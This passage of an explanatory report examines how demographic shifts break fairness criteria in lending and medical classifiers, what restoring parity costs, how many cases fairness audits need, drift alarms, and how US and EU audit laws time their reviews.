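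3. **Find thresholds for many possible selection rates.** For a rate of 40%, for example, the method finds the threshold in each group that selects 40% of its new applicants.

4. **Choose the selection rate with the lowest estimated error.** The method can estimate the error without new outcomes, because it assumes that the model's error rates at each threshold are the same as before.

The first two steps have little effect on parity. The correction keeps applicants in the same order within each group, so at a given selection rate the lender approves the same people with or without it. A lender can therefore restore parity under any kind of shift just by setting thresholds on recent applications, if it is allowed to use each applicant's group. The assumption of a pure base-rate shift matters for estimating errors and choosing the overall selection rate.

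Asiaee and Aryan's test on artificial data fits this. They swapped the two groups' base rates, from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. The equalized odds gap in the table is the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates, in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.7% | 10.6 | 2.9 | 14.4 |
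| New thresholds only | 81.0% | 2.3 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| Full method | 81.0% | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Thresholds tuned on new outcomes | 81.8% | 3.7 | 10.4 | 19.6 |

Setting new thresholds alone gave almost the same results as the full method, and the difference in their parity gaps was much smaller than the variation between runs. Both removed most of the parity gap but made the gap in equalized odds much larger. About 500 new applications per group were enough to bring the parity gap below 5 points.

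On the Adult dataset, Asiaee and Aryan resampled men and women to create three pairs of base rates. The method reduced parity gaps of 18.9, 14.9 and 21.6 points to 1.3, 0.4 and 0.6. But drift can't explain most of the original gaps. In the second case, the new base rates were 20% and 25%, so a model with the same error rates for both sexes would have a parity gap of at most 5 points. Most of the 14.9 points must come from unequal error rates, which a pure base-rate shift doesn't change. So the experiment largely shows that group thresholds can give parity to a model that never had it.

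### Comparisons on real populations

None of the reported tests of these five methods used data that had drifted over time. Researchers created shifts by resampling people, deleting values, changing the mix of groups or generating artificial data, and Ehyaei and colleagues' main test had no shift. Asiaee and Aryan describe a test that uses natural changes between years of a US survey of medical spending but don't report its results. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the Shifty experiments with the same datasets and nearly the same code, so their study doesn't test the method on a new population.

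The comparison that comes closest to being realistic, by Taturyan and colleagues, looks at shifts between places. It tests constrained training, post-processing and Shifty against their own method, which trains 30 simple models, each on data reweighted to a different mix of groups. The method then averages the models so that the overall selection rate stays close to a target whatever the mix.

On Adult and COMPAS, with a simulated change in mix, the method stayed closest to the target in every setting, but its advantage in fairness was less consistent. On COMPAS, it offered a better tradeoff between accuracy and fairness than constrained training or post-processing. On Adult, it lost more accuracy than the other methods when required to come close to demographic parity. With equal opportunity as the criterion, all methods were within half a percentage point of each other in accuracy, and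 the differences in fairness were within the variation between runs.

Taturyan and colleagues also trained income models on census data from California and tested them in 11 other states. Their method again stayed closest to the target, and its accuracy was similar to or higher than the others'. The models made with constrained training and post-processing selected fewer people in states with a larger share of White residents. If a model has parity, it selects every group at the same rate, so a different mix of groups can't by itself change how many people it selects. Either these models had lost parity outside California, or people in the same group differed between states, for example in their jobs and education. A lender can learn little from these results about fairness among its own applicants next year, because fairness changed much more between states than between years in the census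 experiments.

### What it costs to restore parity

The earlier example shows how resetting thresholds affects people. In that example, group B's base rate falls from 50% to 30% and its selection rate falls from 50% to 38%.

To bring group B back to 50%, the lender has to approve another 120 of every 1,000 applicants. The crudest way is to approve a random 19.4% of the 620 it declined. Lowering the threshold works better because it approves the declined applicants with the highest scores. The last column shows the effect of a lower threshold if repayers' and defaulters' scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

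| | Group A | Group B, unchanged model | Group B, random approvals added | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 84% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 35.5% | 33% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 63% | 50% | 54% |
| Extra loans repaid, per 1,000 applicants | – | – | 12 | 28 |
| Extra loans in default, per 1,000 applicants | – | – | 108 | 92 |

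Both ways of restoring parity violate equalized odds and widen the gap in predictive value. More of the people in group B who would repay get loans than before, but most of the extra loans end in default.

The lender could instead approve fewer people in group A. If it randomly withdrew 120 of the 500 approvals per 1,000 applicants, group A's selection rate would fall to 38%, and 96 of those 120 applicants would have repaid. Group A's true positive rate would fall to 61%, so equalized odds would fail again. Asiaee and Aryan's method picks the common selection rate with the lowest estimated error, which may fall between the rates in these two solutions or outside them.

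### Whether parity should be restored when base rates change

Researchers disagree about whether a lender in this position should restore parity. Asiaee and Aryan offer their method to developers committed to demographic parity, for example because the law requires it. They trace the criterion to the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking rule can be discriminatory if it disadvantages a protected group. A fall in group B's base rate doesn't remove that disadvantage. Barrainkua and colleagues add that this kind of discrimination reflects structural unfairness in society. If group B repays less often because layoffs hit it harder, a lender that cuts the group's approvals harms it further.

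The argument against restoring parity is that parity ignores whether people can repay. Barrainkua and colleagues share Hardt and colleagues' objection that a model can satisfy parity while choosing badly in one group, and they call parity controversial when base rates differ a lot. The random approvals in the table illustrate the problem. Defaulting also lowers borrowers' credit scores.

A third approach changes the fairness criterion. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020), by Biswas and Mukherjee, uses proportional equality, under which each group's selection rate should be proportional to its base rate. In the example, group B's base rate is now 60% of group A's, so if the lender approves 50% of group A, it should approve 30% of group B. The unchanged model approves 38% of group B, so the lender would have to approve fewer people in that group to satisfy proportional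 equality, but more to satisfy demographic parity.

Whether parity is worth restoring after base rates change depends largely on what a positive prediction leads to. Suppose a hospital flags patients for extra care with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a disease becomes twice as common in one group, rising from 10% to 20%. The model now flags 20% of that group instead of 12.5%. If the hospital restored parity by randomly removing flags from this group, the true positive rate there would fall from 80% to 50%, and half of the group's sick patients would miss the extra care, which few people would call fairer. The case for parity is stronger when recorded outcomes are biased or when an unneeded positive decision does little harm, as with an invitation to a job interview. Asiaee and Aryan call the choice of criterion a normative decision that their results can't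 settle, and they warn against using changed base rates to dismiss unfairness that has other causes.

Both sides of the dispute also assume that the lender knows the base rate has changed. But the model could select 38% of group B even if half of the group would still repay. This would happen if the model now selects only 56% of those who would repay, perhaps because more people have irregular incomes, and its false positive rate is still 20%. The selection-rate formula would again give an estimated base rate of 30%, although the true rate is 50%. To tell the two situations apart, the lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally decline and wait to see how many repay. In a sample of 120, about 43 would repay if the base rate were still 50%, compared with about 12 if it had fallen to 30%.

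## Monitoring after deployment and what audit laws require

A lender can restore parity only if it notices that parity has failed. How soon it can notice depends on the fairness criterion, because checking each one requires different data.

| Criterion | Data required, besides each applicant's group | When the lender has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Its own decisions | Immediately |
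| Predictive parity | Whether approved applicants repaid | Months or years later |
| Equalized odds | Whether all applicants would have repaid | Never completely |

In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, a default could take 18 to 24 months to show. A lender that calculates predictive parity today is therefore measuring decisions from about two years ago, and its applicants may have changed since. To measure equalized odds, it also has to approve some people it would normally decline, so that it can see whether they repay. Hospitals have an easier task because they can see whether a patient returns even if the model didn't flag that patient, although care prompted by a flag can still change the outcome.

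Data on group membership can also be hard to get. US law generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, except for mortgages. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. However, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a paper on auditing medical risk models, warns that health records often omit or miscode sensitive attributes.

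A company can estimate group membership from names and addresses, but mistakes make the gap in approval rates look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and the groups are the same size. Suppose also that the estimate is wrong for one person in five in each group, whether or not they were approved. Of the people labeled A, 80% belong to A and 20% belong to B, so their approval rate is 48%. The rate for those labeled B is 42%, so the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10.

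### How many cases a check requires

Suppose a lender's true selection rates are 30% in group A and 25% in group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5% significance level, it needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}\approx 1{,}250$$

people from each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number.

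If group B makes up 9% of applicants, the same share as women among patients in the veterans' surgery data, the lender would need about 13,900 applications to get 1,250 from group B. It could stop at about 7,300, because by then it would know group A's rate almost exactly and so would need fewer applications from group B. At 1,000 applications a month, that would still take more than seven months. With one month's data, the lender could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

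Checking equalized odds requires even more data, because only people with the positive outcome count toward the true positive rate. In the surgery data, fewer than 40 women died per quarter. Distinguishing a true positive rate of 75% among women from one of 80% among men would require about 640 deaths among women, even with ten times as many among men. Collecting that many records would take about four years or longer.

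Roy and colleagues show how often audits have too few patients to detect unfairness. They generated artificial records for 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients each, and divided the patients by attributes such as race, income and insurance. The median of the resulting 78 groups had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. The largest gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any disease. But the audit could not reliably detect an age gap smaller than 33 points, so the lack of significance was not evidence that the model treated the age groups alike. Roy and colleagues estimate that detecting a 5-point gap in equalized odds takes about 8,000 patients per group, but in their simulation groups of that size gave only a 73% chance of detection, so the requirement is probably closer to 10,000.

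They recommend printing the smallest detectable gap next to every result. Ferrara proposes something similar, using a standard test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. For each group size, Ferrara's method also gives a range of gaps that the data can't distinguish from zero.

### How a cumulative-sum alarm works

Testing each month separately wastes information, since several slightly bad months in a row are stronger evidence than one. A cumulative-sum alarm adds them up. With the settings that Narla used, it works like this:

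1. The lender sets a limit for the parity gap, here 10 points, and adds a slack of 1 point so that tiny excesses don't count.
2. Each month, it subtracts 11 from the measured gap and adds the result to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, the lender resets it to zero. Otherwise a long good period could hide a later problem.
4. When the total passes 10 points, the alarm goes off.

In symbols, with $G_t$ for the gap in month $t$, $L$ for the limit and $k$ for the slack, the total is

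$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+G_t-L-k).$$

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap, in points | 12 | 14 | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| Gap minus 11 | +1 | +3 | −2 | +4 | +5 |
| Running total | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

In this example, the alarm goes off in month 5. A constant gap of 13 points would set it off in month 6, and a constant gap of 11 points would never set it off.

Chance alone can set off the alarm when a group is small. Suppose the smaller group has 90 applicants a month and the true gap is always 10 points, just within the limit. The measured gap then has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the lender would get a false alarm about every year and a half. Narla also describes a commercial alternative, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which evaluates each period separately and sends an alert when the confidence interval for a bias measure falls outside an allowed range.

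### Tests on simulated drift

Narla tested the alarm on fairness-trained models, whose thresholds he had adjusted for demographic parity. The eight evaluations ranged from criminal justice to school grades and covered 21 combinations of model and dataset, though two evaluations used the same law school data. To simulate drift, Narla moved each parity gap linearly 60% of the way back to its value before the adjustment.

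For nine combinations, the alarm went off within two steps of deployment, before any drift, because the adjustment had never brought the gap below 10 points on test data. This was partly due to very small groups, since Narla measured the gap between the most and least favored groups, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people would have brought one of the nine within the limit. In two other cases, the gap was large because the thresholds had been fitted to the same records as the model. Using separate records reduced one gap from 36 points to 1 and the other from 25 to 4.

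Five combinations, all using the law school data, started within the limit, and the alarm caught their simulated drift after seven or eight steps. The alarm never went off for the remaining seven, but this doesn't mean that those models were more robust. The simulated drift depended on the size of the original gap, so a model with a gap of 1 point before the adjustment could never drift past the limit.

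Roy and colleagues tested a similar alarm on equalized odds. They compared patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public program for people with low incomes, with commercially insured patients. Their alarm compared the gap in each batch of 1,200 patients with the average gap in eight earlier batches, rather than with a fixed limit. In the simulation, the scores of uninsured and Medicaid patients who had the disease fell gradually from the 20th batch on. Raising the alarm threshold reduced false alarms but delayed detection.

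| Alarm threshold, in standard deviations | Drift detected, out of 48 runs | Average delay when detected, in batches | False alarms | Batches per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

At the middle threshold, a faulty model would have scored about 3,000 patients before the alarm. A hospital with 16 such monitors would have about three false alarms for every four batches.

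Roy and colleagues generated three sets of patients for each disease. All 27 false alarms at the middle threshold came from one of these sets, and seven of the eight misses came from another. A threshold tuned on one population can therefore fail on another. This is a serious problem for an alarm meant to detect population changes, because a hospital can tune it only on past patients. The test also favored the alarm in one respect, because the simulated hospital knew every patient's outcome as soon as the batch was complete.

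### Warning signs without outcomes

Because outcomes arrive late, some developers watch for changes in how a model reaches its predictions. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan tested in *FMMO* (2026) whether such changes give warning of unfairness. They trained a random forest on COMPAS without a fairness constraint, then added random noise to the defendants' age and race in the test data.

| False positive rate | Protected group | Other group | Gap |
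|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 37.8% | 10.2% | 27.7 points |
| Mild noise | 44.5% | 13.2% | 31.3 points |
| Strong noise | 70.4% | 36.2% | 34.2 points |

Explanations from TreeSHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide each prediction among the inputs, stayed largely stable. TreeSHAP did not rank age among the five most important inputs before or after the noise, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the problem. Age did drop out of the top five in a second kind of explanation, a simple decision tree fitted to imitate the model.

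Whether the model became less fair depends on the measure. The difference between the false positive rates grew by 6.5 points, but the protected group's rate went from 3.7 times the other group's to 1.9 times. Zafar and colleagues' full system, which combines explanations with two other warning signs, raised an alert in every experiment. Every experiment involved drift, so the results don't show how often the system raises false alarms.

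Counting the model's predictions by group would probably have worked as well, and it is simpler because it requires no outcome data. False positive rates rose by 33 and 26 points while accuracy fell by about 4 points in each group, so the model must also have flagged more of the people who did reoffend. If about half of each group reoffended, the selection rate rose by more than 20 points in both. The auditor would have had to look at each group's rate as well as the gap between them, because both rates can rise without widening the gap.

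### What triggers a review in law

Liu compares the events that trigger a fairness review under several laws and court settlements. None of them is a change in the population.

| Rule | What triggers a review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A year has passed since the last audit | Enforced since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | A substantial modification of the system | Main high-risk rules apply from December 2027 |
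| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Continuous data collection, with no stated trigger | Main high-risk rules apply from December 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | None | Applies from January 2027 |
| SafeRent settlement (tenant screening) | A new score | Approved in November 2024 |
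| Meta settlement | Every four months | Court oversight ran until June 2026 |

Under New York City's law, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the audit and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it measures demographic parity and doesn't need data on outcomes. But an audit that pools a whole year of data can miss recent drift. If a 12-point gap opens in the last three months, after nine months with none, the average gap for the year is only about 3 points.

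The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment to check whether a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. A new assessment is required only when the system itself changes substantially, so a classifier that loses parity because its applicants have changed does not need one. Article 72 comes closer to covering this case because it requires providers to collect performance data for as long as the system is in use, but Liu points out that it does not specify what should lead to a review.

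These duties will have little effect for now. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement formally covers only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems are postponed. Technical standards are also late, and by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of those planned for high-risk systems, on quality management.

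Colorado's 2024 act would have required annual assessments, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that doesn't. The new law gives people notice that a company is using an automated tool, an explanation within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, and the right to have a human reconsider it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Human review can correct individual mistakes, but a rejected applicant can't tell from one decision whether the lender now approves fewer people in their group. Companies must keep records for at least three years, which could help later investigations if the records include group membership. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

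California's new rules, which apply from the same day, also focus on notice and on the right to opt out or appeal. They exempt some hiring and admissions tools from the opt-out, but only if the tool works as intended without unlawful discrimination (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer that relies on this exemption has a reason to keep testing the tool, since drift could make it discriminatory after the first test.

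Federal enforcement has weakened. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules for organizations that receive federal funds. Job applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote the doctrine into statute for employment in 1991 and neither step repeals that law.

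### Whether audits should follow the population

Liu argues that "fairness audits should run on the market's clock, not the calendar's". In Cook County's southern suburbs, fixed official home values became fairer solely because prices changed. Neither a yearly audit nor one triggered by modifications would have been timed to catch this. Some changes come even faster. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, describe a breast cancer screening model that, without being changed itself, recalled three times as many patients after a software update to the mammography equipment.

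Deho and colleagues found that, for classifiers, the size of a population change is a poor guide to its effect on fairness. House prices are a special case, because recent sales are enough to show whether fixed official values are becoming more or less fair. A lender checking demographic parity can count approvals in each group directly, so it makes more sense to trigger an audit when the measured gap in approval rates changes than when the applicants change. This also takes little extra work, because a lender that records group membership already has the data.

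The population can also change faster than an employer can collect enough data to detect the effect. An employer with 500 applicants a year, 9% of them from the smaller group, would need more than 14 years to collect the 7,300 cases in the earlier example. More frequent audits would mostly measure noise. Employers that use the same tool could pool their data, but a gap at one of them might then disappear in the average.

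Businesses also want to know in advance what they must do and when. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that Colorado's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. He asks for at least twelve months to comply and for an estimate of the costs. Colorado's draft rules don't require audits, but an audit that could fall due in any month would be even harder to plan for. Setting a numerical trigger in advance would answer part of this objection, because companies would know what would trigger an audit, though not when it would happen.

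A stronger argument for requiring audits on a fixed schedule is that outsiders can check compliance. Anyone can see whether an employer has published an audit in the past year, but only the employer can see whether its selection rates have shifted. Even so, New York City has enforced its annual audit rule badly. In December 2025, the state comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received two complaints in two years, and its telephone line correctly routed 3 of 12 test calls about the law.

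A trigger that depends on a company's own measurements would be even easier to evade, because the company could delay the measurement or choose a favorable one. Self-reporting by the city's own agencies carries a similar risk. A later state audit criticized the city for relying on voluntary risk assessments and on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

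Regulators could combine the two approaches by keeping a yearly audit as a minimum and adding an alarm whose settings the company can't change on its own. Medical regulation already uses a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer and a regulator agree in advance which updates the manufacturer may make. Rotalinti and colleagues, a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, recommend judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact before deciding how to respond. A lender's plan might require it to report selection rates by group every month, commission an audit within 60 days of an alarm, and reset its thresholds within an agreed range. That would work for demographic parity. For equalized odds, the alarm would come about two years late, and only if the lender had kept approving a random sample of people it would normally decline.
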